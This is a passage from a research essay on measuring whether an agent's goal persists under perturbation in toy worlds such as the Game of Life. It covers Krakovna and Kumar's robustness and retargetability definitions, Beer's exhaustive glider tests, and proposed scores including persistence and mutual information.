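A critical review published below the essay objects that most of this is not new. Dynamical systems theory already has the concept of an attractor, roughly a set of states that a system moves into and then stays in. The reviewer adds that the phrase about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin of attraction will reach the target anyway. The more serious objection is that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer any world in a class without knowing in advance which one it is in. Otherwise bacteria and runaway global warming would be classed with AI. A partial answer for toy worlds is to put the same agent into many contexts without telling it which one it is in, as the formal definitions for Life do.

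### Targets and contexts in Life

Krakovna and Kumar turn robustness and retargetability into definitions. Let $\text{step}^n(b)$ be the board that follows from board $b$ after $n$ steps. The target set $P$ is a set of boards, which they call a property, and $C$ is a set of contexts. A pattern $p$ is robust for $P$ within $C$ if

$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that } \text{step}^n(c(p)) \in P$$

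So from every context in $C$, the run must eventually reach the target set. The basin of attraction of $p$ and $P$ is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. Every perturbation is a context in $C$. For example, a context might contain a glider that will reach the agent some steps later. The definition leaves out changes the experimenter makes during a run, and Krakovna and Kumar suspect that contexts can't reproduce all of them.

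For the eater, $P$ has one member, the board with the eater alone. An early version of the post called the eater robust in any context where the board holds only the eater and approaching spaceships (moving patterns such as gliders). A reader pointed out that the true claim is much weaker, since the eater absorbs only gliders that travel along one diagonal and are far enough apart for it to recover in between. But the basin also contains contexts without gliders, because much debris dies out by itself.

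Reaching a target set is a weak requirement. Let $P$ be all boards with a block in a certain place. A block in that place is then robust for $P$ in every context, even if a glider destroys it ten steps later, because the run is in $P$ at step zero. A persistence test needs the stricter condition that Krakovna and Kumar mention, in which the run must enter $P$ and stay there from some step on.

The definition can also help an experimenter guess an unknown goal, by fixing $p$ and $C$ and looking for the smallest $P$ for which $p$ is robust. Krakovna and Kumar call this $P$ the minimal property and relate it to a behavioural objective, the goal a system appears to have in a given range of situations. For an eater facing suitable gliders, the minimal property is again the eater alone. For a block among other motionless patterns that don't touch it, the minimal property contains a separate board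 for every context, so the block doesn't bring about anything in particular.

Even for the eater, the size of the target set may not be enough to identify the goal. Suppose every context in $C$ has exactly one glider, far away on the diagonal that leads to the eater. Every run then passes through the same board, with the glider one step from contact, before reaching the board with the eater alone. Each of these two boards forms a target set with one member, so by size alone "about to be hit" is as good a goal for the eater as "alone on the grid". The stricter condition rules out "about to be hit" because no run stays there.

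Krakovna and Kumar define retargetability relative to a set $G$ of possible goals. A pattern $p$ is retargetable for $G$ if there is a set of contexts $C$ such that, for every target set $P_i$ in $G$, a small change to $p$ gives a pattern $p_i$ that is robust for $P_i$ within $C$. Their first example is a glider gun, a pattern that keeps firing gliders in one direction. Each of the four possible goals is a glider in a different quadrant of the board, and rotating the gun by a quarter turn switches from one goal to the next. The rotation alters dozens of cells, so it is a small change only in the sense that its description is short.

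Their second example is a Turing machine built in Life. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Suppose this one squares numbers. With 5 on the input tape, it is robust for "the output tape contains 25", and with 6 it is robust for "the output tape contains 36". A small change to the tape changes the target, but many people would say that the machine has the same goal in both cases, which is to square its input. The definition can't settle whether the goal is the same, because the example assigns a separate target set to each input.

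### The empty board and the size of a set

Krakovna and Kumar at first considered the empty board an optimizing system. Its target set has one member, the empty board, and many other boards lead to it, such as one with a single live cell. They then realised that the same reasoning covers every finite pattern. If someone adds a lone live cell ten squares from a block, the cell dies in one step and only the block remains. The block therefore returns to a one-member target set from infinitely many contexts, although a glider that hits it always moves or destroys it. They added a note saying that a criterion that every finite pattern meets is not very interesting.

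A reader replied that the result is acceptable if one treats the lone cell and the distant pattern as two independent systems that don't affect each other before each has reached its own target. This suggests that experiments should count a context only if it changes at least one of the agent's own cells during the run. This rule excludes the distant live cell but still counts the glider that hits the eater. It also weakens the examples of retargetability. The contexts for the glider gun and the Turing machine contain only motionless patterns that don't overlap with the machinery. If these patterns are also far enough away, they change none of the agent's cells, so neither example shows meaningful robustness.

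The definitions also depend on measuring size. An optimizing system should have a small target set and cope with a large set of contexts, but Krakovna and Kumar have no satisfactory way to measure the size of either set. They consider counting the members of a set, counting live cells, and measuring the smallest rectangle around those cells. They also consider Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and Levin complexity, which also accounts for the program's running time.

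Counting the contexts in a set works badly on an infinite grid. A glider can start at any distance from the eater, so there are infinitely many contexts with one glider on the eater's good diagonal. There are also infinitely many with one glider on any diagonal, and the two infinities are the same size. By this measure, an eater that absorbed gliders from everywhere would be no more robust than the real one. Another reader suggested borrowing from statistical physics, where entropy measures the size of a set of states, and treating every arrangement of the grid as equally likely. But on a large board, nearly all arrangements are random mixtures of live and dead cells, and contexts with a single glider almost never come up.

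Experimenters should state how often each kind of perturbation occurs and report the share of perturbations from which the agent recovers. If the 56 ways for a glider to approach an eater are equally likely, the eater recovers from 1 in 56. The experimenter chooses these frequencies, but readers can see them and try others.

### Must a goal that is easy to change be fragile?

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that it is hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. A small change is enough to make a retargetable agent pursue something else, and something in its surroundings might make that change, such as a glider that alters the Turing machine's input tape. They leave open how strong this tradeoff is.

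One part of the argument is certainly right. Suppose a small change turns $p$ into $p'$, whose target set shares no boards with that of $p$. If $C$ includes a context that makes this change before $p$ has reached its target, and does nothing else, the run ends in the wrong target set, so $p$ is not robust within $C$. If $C$ includes no such context, the existence of the small change doesn't show that $p$ lacks robustness within $C$. The conflict therefore depends on whether the surroundings can make the change, which may be hard even when the change is small.

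Suppose an agent stores its goal as a single symbol, and noise alters that symbol in 1% of runs. The goal then changes in 1% of runs. If the agent instead keeps three copies in different places and follows the majority, and noise affects each copy independently, the goal changes in only about 0.03% of runs. But a designer can still rewrite the goal with a very short instruction, "put the new symbol in every copy". Flint makes a similar point about the tree, which would grow leaves of a different shape only if someone changed the genetic code in all its cells at once. Copies increase the number of cells that must be altered to change the goal, but hardly lengthen the description of that change. So the tradeoff is severe if altering a few cells can change the agent's goal, and much weaker if only a coordinated alteration can.

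A lock would have a similar effect. Suppose the agent accepts a new goal only after a specific sequence of twenty signals, each a glider or a gap. A random sequence would match about once in a million times. But the formal definition requires the agent to succeed from every context in $C$, so if $C$ contains all possible sequences, the agent is not robust, because one of them opens the lock. If success in 99.99% of contexts were enough, the same agent would be both robust and retargetable.

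So a goal that is easy to change can still survive random disturbances, but it is fragile if the context contains someone who knows the code and wants a different goal. A more immediate obstacle in Life is that a stray glider could ruin the copies, the voting machinery and the lock, since all of them would be patterns. In 2021, a reader of Krakovna and Kumar's post said that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

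### Goals as attractors

Writers in a second tradition, which goes back to cybernetics, have long worried that a goal cannot cause anything now because it lies in the future. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* sets out this puzzle. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, answers that no backward causation is necessary. He reviews several properties by which people have tried to define goal-directedness: equifinality (reaching the same end from different beginnings), plasticity, persistence, concerted action and negative feedback. In his view, the idea that a goal is a far-from-equilibrium attractor explains them all. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a constant supply of energy to remain as it is, like a hovering bird but unlike a ball at the bottom of a valley. His definition would exclude the rock that falls down a well. Busseniers, Veloz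 and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, take a related approach and define perturbation, action and goal for self-maintaining networks of chemical reactions.

Life has no energy, so there is no way to say whether an eater is far from equilibrium. Only the attractor half of the definition applies, so the eater is again too much like the ball. One option is to use a reversible world instead, where an experimenter could check whether an agent still reaches its target when it cannot move the record of the damage elsewhere.

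Another difficulty is that an agent's goal can change without any perturbation. An animal that has eaten, for example, stops looking for food. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, allow for this by describing goals as transient attractors, which connect through means and ends to the agent's maintenance of itself. If they are right, comparing a perturbed agent with its own earlier behaviour can mislead, because its goal may have changed even without the perturbation. The experimenter should instead compare it with an unperturbed copy at the same point in the run.

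Counting self-maintenance as a goal can hide the loss of other goals. In *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, CLEA, a research centre in Brussels, calls survival the primary and universal goal, with many others subordinate to it. On this view, any agent that survives a perturbation has kept at least one goal. That is a reasonable description of the eater. But a Flow-Lenia creature that used to climb a chemical gradient might hold its shape after a collision and drift aimlessly, and it would still count as having kept a goal.

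### Guarding a heart

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) starts from the theory of general AI, where an agent usually exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment. Orseau and Ring first let the two share storage, then let the environment perform all of the agent's computations. In such a world the agent's program is not stored anywhere protected, so the safest way to state the goal is as a condition on the world.

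Suppose an experimenter picks a motionless Life pattern, calls it the heart, and says that the agent's goal is to preserve it. The target set is all boards that contain the heart in its place, and the run must never leave this set. An eater beside the heart could protect it from gliders on one diagonal. Unlike the eater alone on the grid, this agent has a goal outside its own body, so it can succeed even if a glider destroys the eater, as long as the heart stays intact.

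The experimenter can test whether the agent helps the heart survive by running the same context again without the agent. If the heart survives anyway, the agent has contributed nothing. Without this test, any nearby pattern would get credit for the heart's survival even when nothing threatened it.

This control is still not enough. In three of the six ways a glider can hit a block, both disappear, so a block in the right spot could save the heart once. A second glider on the same path would get through, whereas the eater could absorb it. This makes the eater a better guard than the block, but it doesn't show that guarding is the eater's goal. If the experimenter moves the heart and the gliders aimed at it a few cells to one side, the eater stays where it was and absorbs nothing. The case for such a goal would be much stronger for an agent that moved with the heart or rebuilt it after a hit.

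### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main example is a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese. They criticise MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which the mouse is directed towards the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for cheese" predicts its moves. If the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, and a searching mouse looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every move is again equally good. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be directed towards something it can't affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this covers the black hole depends on how one models the situation.

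Their deeper objection is that one can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and there is no general way to tell whether the agent's goal includes it. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want it now or at some point. The same objection applies to the statistical tests for a goal discussed under scoring.

Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the agent helps, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because a network's weights determine what it does, so networks that learned different tasks must have weights that differ in some relevant way, even if these classifiers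 didn't find it.

In a toy world there is a good reply to much of this. Once the observer has chosen $P$ and $C$, anyone who runs the same boards will get the same answer about whether $p$ is robust for $P$ within $C$. The experimenter can also put the cheese back and see whether the mouse goes for it. Experiments can often settle questions of detail too. For the creature that climbs a gradient, "reach the source" and "reach the highest concentration" fit the same behavior in every ordinary run, but the experimenter can distinguish them by adding a false peak with no source under it.

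No number of runs will exclude every rival description, because a target set enlarged with boards that never came up fits the evidence equally well. The choice of description can also reverse the verdict. If the creature leaves the source for the false peak, an observer who took its goal to be the source will report that the goal changed, while one who took it to be the highest concentration will report that it persisted. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them, and they recommend watching behaviour in simulations under varying constraints. For a persistence test, this means writing down the target set and its closest rivals before the first perturbation, along with a context that would distinguish each pair of candidates. A report that the goal persisted then means that the agent still pursues the same goal from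 that list.

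## Choosing and applying the perturbation

After writing down a target set and its closest rivals, the experimenter chooses what to disturb and how. This choice limits which outcomes can occur. For example, a wall between a gradient-climbing creature and the gradient's source may put the goal out of reach, but is unlikely to give the creature a new goal.

### What to disturb

Changing the surroundings is the mildest choice because it leaves the agent intact at first. If the agent no longer reaches the source after a wall is added, the experimenter can remove the wall and see whether the agent resumes its climb.

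Damage to the agent's body tests whether it can repair itself. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) added or removed one or two live cells in a large number of self-maintaining Life patterns. They found that few patterns recover and that no motionless pattern was the most resilient to more than one kind of damage. A reader of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* pointed out that the block recovers after losing any one of its four cells, but not after a live cell is added next to it. Both changes affect a single cell, so the number of changed cells is a poor measure of a perturbation's severity.

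Some agents store their goal separately from the rest of their machinery, so the experimenter can change the stored goal alone. Suppose a Botworld robot's program contains a list of the items it collects, and the experimenter replaces them with different items. We would expect the robot to start collecting the new items. If it keeps collecting the old ones, either it has another copy of the goal or the list never controlled what it collected.

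The experimenter can also change the laws of the world. Owens and Stepney (2010), in *The Game of Life Rules on Penrose Tilings*, describe Life's behaviour as very sensitive to changes in the rule. They studied a change to the grid instead, replacing the squares with a tiling that never repeats, so the layout of a cell's neighbours varies from place to place. Changing the rule or the grid affects the agent, its surroundings and sometimes the target at once, which makes the cause of a failure hard to trace. Such changes are more useful for checking whether a result depends on some detail of the world, such as Lenia's step size.

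### From outside the world or from inside

An experimenter can perturb the agent externally, by stopping the run and flipping a cell by hand, or embed the perturbation, by setting up the starting board so that something arrives later and does the damage. Krakovna and Kumar's contexts allow only embedded perturbations. They see this as an advantage because it takes into account how much disturbance Life can produce by itself. With contexts, the starting board also determines what hits the agent, where and when. For example, starting a glider one cell further back delays the collision by four steps.

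A reader of their post saw no fundamental difference between embedded and external perturbations, since one can always enlarge the world to include the experimenter. But Krakovna and Kumar seem right to suspect that contexts can't reproduce every external perturbation, for at least two reasons. First, some Life boards, known as Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor, so if the experimenter's flips produce one, no incoming pattern could have produced it. Second, an embedded perturbation has to reach its target. Another reader noted that nothing in Life spreads into empty space faster than a glider moves, so nothing that starts behind a glider can catch up with it. An experimenter, however, can flip a cell on the glider's tail at any moment.

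Contexts also exclude changes to the update rule, and they exclude random noise because a deterministic world has no source of chance. Embedded perturbations are a fairer test of how an agent fares in its own world, but external ones are better for finding out what each part of the agent does, because they can change one cell and nothing else.

The experimenter also has to choose when to perturb the agent. A perturbation at the start is the easiest to apply, but it requires a separate run to see what the agent does when undisturbed. A perturbation mid-run lets the experimenter compare the agent's behavior before and after in the same run. Repeated perturbations show whether the agent recovers before the next one arrives, and a single perturbation can miss recovery that is too slow. The reader who explained the glider's speed also sketched a pattern that could absorb any single glider. Its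 outer wall would collapse predictably when hit, and machinery inside would rebuild it, but so slowly that two gliders a million steps apart could still defeat the pattern.

*Cellular automata and self-organized criticality* describes a way to repeat an embedded perturbation. The experimenter runs a random Life board until only motionless and blinking patterns remain, throws a glider onto it, waits for the board to settle again, and then throws another.

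### Every case, a sample or the worst

The experimenter can try every perturbation in some range, draw a random sample, or search for the most damaging one. Trying every perturbation tests the whole range, but is only practical when the range is small.

Random sampling works for ranges of any size, and the Lenia experiments with obstacles use it, but it easily misses rare failures. If an agent passes all of 1,000 random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

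A search finds rare failures but doesn't show how rare they are. Kumar and colleagues in effect ran such a search in Core War when they evolved a specialist against each human-written warrior. A warrior that does well against most opponents may still lose to one evolved to beat it.

### Every neighbourhood a glider can have

Randall Beer's studies of the glider, which began with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), are the model of an exhaustive test. Autopoiesis is the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's term for the way a living thing keeps producing its own parts and boundary. They called the disturbances that such a system can undergo without losing its identity its cognitive domain, using "cognitive" in a sense broad enough to apply even to bacteria. A glider's cognitive domain is small enough to measure.

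Beer counts the glider as its five live cells plus the 17 dead cells that touch them, 22 in all. This matches Krakovna and Kumar's default mask. The dead cells belong to the glider because it can't make its next move unless they are dead. A ring of 24 more cells surrounds these 22. Each can be live or dead, so the glider has $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible immediate surroundings.

As it moves, a glider alternates between two shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Each comes in four orientations and two mirror images, making 16 configurations. Life's rule works the same way when the whole board is rotated or reflected, so testing one wedge and one rocket is enough. In 2014, Beer put each of them into all 16,777,216 possible surroundings, with the rest of the board empty. He ran the rule for one step and checked whether a glider, including its border of dead cells, was still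 there. The wedge survived in 72,440 cases, or 0.43%, and the rocket in 22,496, or 0.13%.

Beer sorted the survivors into six classes according to what the glider did next, and named the classes after colours.

| Class | Shape before | Cases | Shape after | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge | 8,320 | Rocket | Unchanged, as on an empty board |
| Blue | Wedge | 21,112 | Wedge | Unchanged, but one step ahead in its cycle |
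| Brown | Wedge | 8,192 | Rocket | Reversed |
| Orange | Wedge | 34,816 | Rocket | Reversed |
| Gray | Rocket | 15,456 | Wedge | Unchanged, as on an empty board |
| Green | Rocket | 7,040 | Rocket | Turned by 90 degrees |

The size of each class follows from Life's rule. In the brown class, for example, one of the wedge's dead cells has three live neighbours inside the glider and one neighbour in the ring. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and this one must stay dead, so the ring cell must be live. Another dead cell has two live neighbours inside the glider, so its neighbour in the ring must be dead. By the same reasoning, five more ring cells must be dead and another six can form only four patterns. The remaining eleven can take any value, which gives $2^{11} \times 4 = 8{,}192$ cases.

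A glider's heading can stand in for a goal, though a glider has no goal in any rich sense. Among the survivors, 59% of wedges reverse direction and 31% of rockets turn aside. A test that scored only survival would count all of these as successes.

In every class except black and gray, the ring must contain at least two separate groups of live cells. A second glider can supply only one group, so on an otherwise empty board it may destroy the glider it touches or leave it unaffected, but can't turn it. We therefore can't test whether a glider's heading persists by colliding it with another glider, the most familiar embedded perturbation in Life, unless other live cells are nearby.

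Beer drew the results as an interaction graph, with 16 points for the glider's configurations and arrows for the changes between them. By following the arrows, an experimenter can bring a glider from any configuration to any other in at most four steps. The graph leaves out the glider's position, so bringing it to a particular place would require a much larger graph, with 16 points for every cell of the board.

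### When the surroundings keep changing

Steering a glider in this way works only if the experimenter resets the ring by hand after every step. In Life itself, the ring changes by the same rule as the glider, and each affects the other. Maturana and Varela call this mutual influence structural coupling. To study it, Beer set the ring once, on an otherwise empty board, and then let the rule run.

Of the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives for one step, it survives only 4,458 for two steps, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. The one-step test overstates survival beyond ten steps by a factor of 32. In this simple setting, an experimenter working by hand could put a wedge through 208 different five-step sequences of classes that it would survive, but only five of these sequences occur when the ring evolves by itself. After the second step, these gliders move as if nothing were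 there.

In another respect, the one-step figures make the glider look more fragile than it usually is, because they give every pattern in the ring the same weight, and in most patterns about half the cells are live. Life boards rarely stay that dense for long. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer found that most random starts on 100-by-100 boards settle to a state where about 2.9% of cells are live. If live cells were scattered independently at that density, all 24 cells of the ring would be dead about half the time. Live cells on real boards are more clustered, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that a glider's chance of surviving its next step on an ordinary board is not 0.43%. The exhaustive test gives the outcome for each pattern, but the experimenter still has to find out how often each pattern occurs.

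### Deriving the limits of survival

*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) obtains the same interaction graph without trying every case. It describes the glider as a network of processes. A process is one application of Life's rule to a cell and its eight neighbours, which switches the cell on, switches it off or leaves it as it is. The result of one process helps determine others at the next step. At the glider's edge, where some neighbours are unknown, a process stands for a class of possibilities. The full network has 352 processes and 5,912 links. An algorithm fits the processes together and recovers the 16 glider configurations and the changes between them.

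They used the graph to derive a viability constraint, which is the boundary between the conditions in which the glider survives and those in which it doesn't. They distinguish extrinsic constraints from intrinsic ones. An extrinsic constraint is imposed from outside, as when a modeller declares a simulated cell dead because a chemical has fallen below a chosen level. Davis's use of total cell value to decide whether a Lenia glider persists is also extrinsic. An intrinsic constraint follows from how the entity itself works.

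For the glider, Beer and colleagues considered 78 cells: the glider's 22, the ring of 24, and a second ring of 32. They included the second ring because the glider moves into part of the first ring, whose next state depends partly on the second. About $1.44 \times 10^{17}$ arrangements of these cells have a glider in the middle. In about $1.83 \times 10^{14}$ of them, or roughly one in 790, the glider is still there after one step. This share is lower than in the 2014 test, probably because the outer ring was empty in that test.

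The cells that matter for the glider's survival change from one transition to the next, so an experimenter has no fixed set of vital cells to attack or protect. Only the glider's own cells and the first ring affect it. According to Beer and colleagues, it can't sense the cells in the second ring that help determine whether it is about to be destroyed.

### The same glider or a new one

All these counts rely on a rule for deciding whether the glider present after a step is the same individual as before. Beer treats the later glider as the same individual if it lies entirely within the earlier one's light cone, the region that the earlier glider's cells could have influenced in that step.

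Without a rule of this kind, an experimenter who only looked for a glider before and after would often mistake a replacement for a survivor on a crowded board. If each cell starts live with a probability of about 0.23, the value at which chance gliders are most common, a board of 100 by 100 cells contains about 1.2 gliders on average. Almost all of them are destroyed in the first step, but new ones form from other debris in the same step, and the number of gliders keeps rising until about step 60.

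The same problem affects the devices that Life enthusiasts use to turn gliders. In every case that Beer had examined by 2014, the device destroyed the original glider and built another a few steps later. If a glider hits a boat and a glider then leaves at a right angle to the first one's path, the second is therefore probably a new glider, and its heading isn't evidence that the first glider's goal changed.

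Beer and colleagues count a pattern as having ceased to exist if its organisation breaks down to any degree. They acknowledge that this strict standard is partly the observer's choice, and that the boundary would move if a pattern that rebuilt itself immediately counted as having survived. The choice matters a great deal for the eater, which takes four steps to recover its shape after a glider hits it and so, by the strict standard, would presumably cease to exist every time it absorbed one. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) illustrates a milder case, in which two extra live cells appear on the edge of a block and disappear a step later.

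A looser standard makes more sense for a test of goal persistence, because recovery from damage is part of what the test is meant to detect. But the experimenter needs to set a time limit in advance. For example, the eater's seven live cells might have to be back in place within ten steps. Without a limit, a new eater that happened to form there much later would count as a recovery.

### The reach of an exhaustive test

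Each added cell doubles the number of cases. A computer that tests a million cases per second can test every combination of the 24 cells in the first ring in 17 seconds. Adding the second ring brings the total to 56 cells, which would take the same computer about 2,300 years. Beer therefore only sampled these larger surroundings. In one sampled run, the glider left a block behind and kept moving, and in another it produced a second glider.

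One of two ways to raise the limit is to make the world smaller. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer used Life boards small enough to map both how the surroundings change the glider and how the glider changes the surroundings, and so to derive every possible life of a glider on them. But a board that small has little room for anything besides the glider, let alone an agent with a distant target.

The other way is to derive the cognitive domain from the rule, as Beer and colleagues did for the glider. Gaul extended this method to Larger than Life, a family of automata whose cells can depend on many more neighbours. One of his patterns, a blinker in a world where every cell has 120 neighbours, has two configurations and three classes of survivable perturbation. Trying every case there would be infeasible. Gaul also extended the theory to RealLife, a version with continuous space, but in 2024 Beer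 and colleagues did not yet know how to apply their procedure to continuous automata such as Lenia.

Even a complete cognitive domain describes only the next step, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have reached a target a thousand steps away. In principle, an experimenter could chain the steps together, but this requires the same kind of map for the surroundings, which are usually far larger than the agent.

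The cognitive domain also includes no goal except staying in existence. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has argued that self-production alone provides only a pass or a fail, whereas a living thing also regulates itself in relation to the limits of its survival and so can do better or worse. Beer replies that a glider already does more than pass or fail, because each perturbation it survives leaves it in a particular state, which affects what it can withstand next. He is right, and the effect is large, since a glider in its wedge form survives more than three times as many surroundings as one in its rocket form. But a glider turns into a rocket on schedule whether or not a threat is coming, so this change is not the kind of regulation Di Paolo describes.

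## Scoring whether the goal persisted

Beer's counts record whether a glider is still there one step after a perturbation. Testing whether a goal persisted requires following each run for longer and scoring what happens numerically.

### Four simple scores

Suppose the experimenter applies $N$ perturbations and gives perturbation $i$ a weight $w_i$, its assumed frequency, so that the weights add up to 1. Let $b_i(n)$ be the state of the world $n$ steps after that perturbation, $b_0(n)$ the state at the same moment of an undisturbed run, $P$ the target set and $T$ a deadline. The two most obvious scores are shares:

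$$\text{survival} = \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{success} = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the agent still exists as the same kind of pattern at step $T$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the run enters $P$ by step $T$ and is still there at the deadline, without having left in between. Otherwise they are 0. The other two scores describe a single run:

$$\tau_i = \min\{\,n \le T : b_i(m) \in P \text{ for every } m \text{ from } n \text{ to } T\,\} \qquad\qquad D_i = \max_{n \le T}\, d\big(b_i(n),\, b_0(n)\big)$$

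The recovery time $\tau_i$ is the step at which the run enters the target set and stays there. The largest deviation $D_i$ is the furthest the run gets from the undisturbed one, measured by a distance $d$ such as the number of cells that differ or how far a creature is from where it would have been.

A creature can score perfectly on all four measures even though its goal has changed. Suppose a collision turns a creature that climbs a gradient to its source into one that heads for light. If a lamp stands at the source, the creature still survives, follows its old path, and reaches the source as fast as before. To detect the change, the experimenter would have to separate the lamp from the source.

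That suggests a fifth score. After each perturbation, the experimenter copies the surviving agent into a probe, a fresh context in which the candidate targets lie far apart, and sets $g_i$ to 1 if the agent heads for the original one. Then

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i s_i}$$

A damaged agent that moves slowly towards the source still counts as keeping its goal, even if it never arrives. Dividing by the number of survivors keeps destroyed agents from counting as agents with a changed goal. With two candidate targets, however, an aimless agent will head for the right one about half the time, so a persistence of 50% may be due to chance.

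### Sixty-four ways to disturb a block

The block from the Game of Life is small enough to work out all of this by hand. Draw a four-by-four window with the block's four live cells in the middle, flip one cell in the window, and let the rule run. There are 16 possible flips:

- If the flip removes one of the four live cells, the gap has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step.
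- If it adds a live cell at one of the window's four corners, the nearest cell of the block now has four live neighbours and dies, while two dead cells beside it come alive. The result is a boat, which is also motionless.
- If it adds a live cell at one of the eight places along the block's sides, the pattern is gone after four steps.

A six-by-six window adds a ring of 20 cells. An extra live cell at one of the ring's corners dies without effect. A live cell next to a corner brings one cell alive at the block's side before it dies, and the block collapses as before. A live cell in either of the two middle places on a side brings two cells alive, which extend the block to a two-by-three rectangle. The rectangle then turns into a beehive, a motionless six-cell pattern. Any single live cell further out dies without affecting the block.

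| Window | Flips | Back to the block | Another still life | Empty board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 | 8 |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 12 | 16 |
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 36 (56%) | 12 | 16 |

In a window of 100 by 100 cells, the block would recover from 99.7% of flips, but only because the larger window contains more cells that don't affect the block. Counting a perturbation only if it changes at least one of the agent's own cells, as suggested earlier, removes this effect. That leaves 32 flips, of which the block recovers from four, so the score is 12.5% for every window of six by six cells or larger.

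The choice of target matters as much. In the smallest window, the block succeeds in 25% of cases if the target is "the block in its place", in 50% if it is "something is still alive", and in 100% if it is "the board has stopped changing". An experimenter using the last target would report that the block is perfectly robust, even though half of the perturbations wipe it out.

Recovery time and deviation mislead here too. The average recovery time is one step, but it covers only the four runs that recover and leaves out the 12 that never do. It is safer to give those 12 runs an infinite recovery time and report the median, which is infinite for this window. Deviation misleads because a flip that destroys the block never makes the board differ from the undisturbed one by more than five cells, which looks mild on a board of thousands.

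### Noise in the instructions

A thought experiment from agent foundations provides a different kind of test for agents that follow written instructions. An automaton builds an AI system by following the instructions on a punched tape, one stretch of which holds the goal of broadcasting a certain signal towards Pluto. Somebody scrambles part of the tape before the automaton reads it, and a hundred years later an observer near Pluto listens for the signal. If the scrambled part was a construction step, the observer usually hears nothing. If it was redundant, the signal is unchanged. If it was the goal, the observer hears a different signal and can infer the altered instructions from it.

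Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures how much knowing the outcome $O$ reduces one's uncertainty about what the tape said, $G$:

$$I(G;O) = \sum_{g,o} p(g,o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(g,o)}{p(g)\,p(o)}$$

Suppose the noise picks one of four goals with equal probability, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The system visibly breaks with probability $q$, regardless of the goal, and otherwise pursues the goal on the tape. The observer learns both bits when the system works and nothing about the goal when it breaks, so the mutual information is $2(1-q)$ bits, or 1.5 bits when $q = 1/4$. If the broken system instead sends one of the four signals at random, the observer can't tell which outcomes to disregard, and the mutual information drops to about 1.0 bit.

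A construction step gives a very different result. If only one of 256 equally likely strings makes the machine start, the outcome carries about 0.04 bits of information on the string. A second round of noise also helps distinguish a new goal from a failure to start, because a new goal changes the signal again, while a machine that failed to start will probably fail again.

The test covers two separate questions, so a high score does not always mean that the goal persisted. The first is robustness, or whether the original goal still reaches the outcome when noise strikes elsewhere, such as in the construction steps or the weather on the way to Pluto. To measure it, the experimenter holds the goal fixed, disturbs everything else and calculates the success and persistence scores. The second is retargetability, or whether an edit to the goal reaches the outcome. To measure it, the experimenter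 varies the goal and calculates the mutual information. An agent that scores the full 2 bits on retargetability has let noise replace its goal every time. A designer who wants to correct the agent would hope for this result, but someone who fears accidental damage would want the opposite.

A low score is also ambiguous. If an agent follows the majority of three copies of its goal, scrambling one copy has no more effect than scrambling an irrelevant stretch of tape. The experimenter has to alter all three copies together to find out that they matter.

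A high score also doesn't require the agent to pursue the goal on the tape. An agent that always swaps two of the four goals, bringing gold when the tape specifies silver and silver when it specifies gold, still scores 2 bits, because the observer can infer the tape's goal from the metal. A high score doesn't even require an agent. In Life, a glider crossing an empty board carries one bit, its presence or absence, over any distance. The glider would lose that bit if a block were in its way, whereas an agent with a goal might get around the block. The mutual-information test is therefore much more informative with obstacles in place than on an empty board.

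### Information an agent needs

An experimenter can also leave the agent and its surroundings intact and disturb only what the agent knows about its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this method to distinguish syntactic from semantic information. Syntactic information is any statistical correlation between a system and its environment, and semantic information is the part of it that the system needs to continue existing.

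To measure how well a system $X$ still exists at time $\tau$, they use the negative entropy of its possible states:

$$V(p_{X_\tau}) = \sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

This viability is highest, at zero, when the system is certain to be in one particular state, and falls as the probability spreads over more states. The reasoning is that only a tiny share of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is almost certainly dead. The experimenter then reruns the world with the initial correlation between system and environment broken, and subtracts the new viability from the original to get the value of the information.

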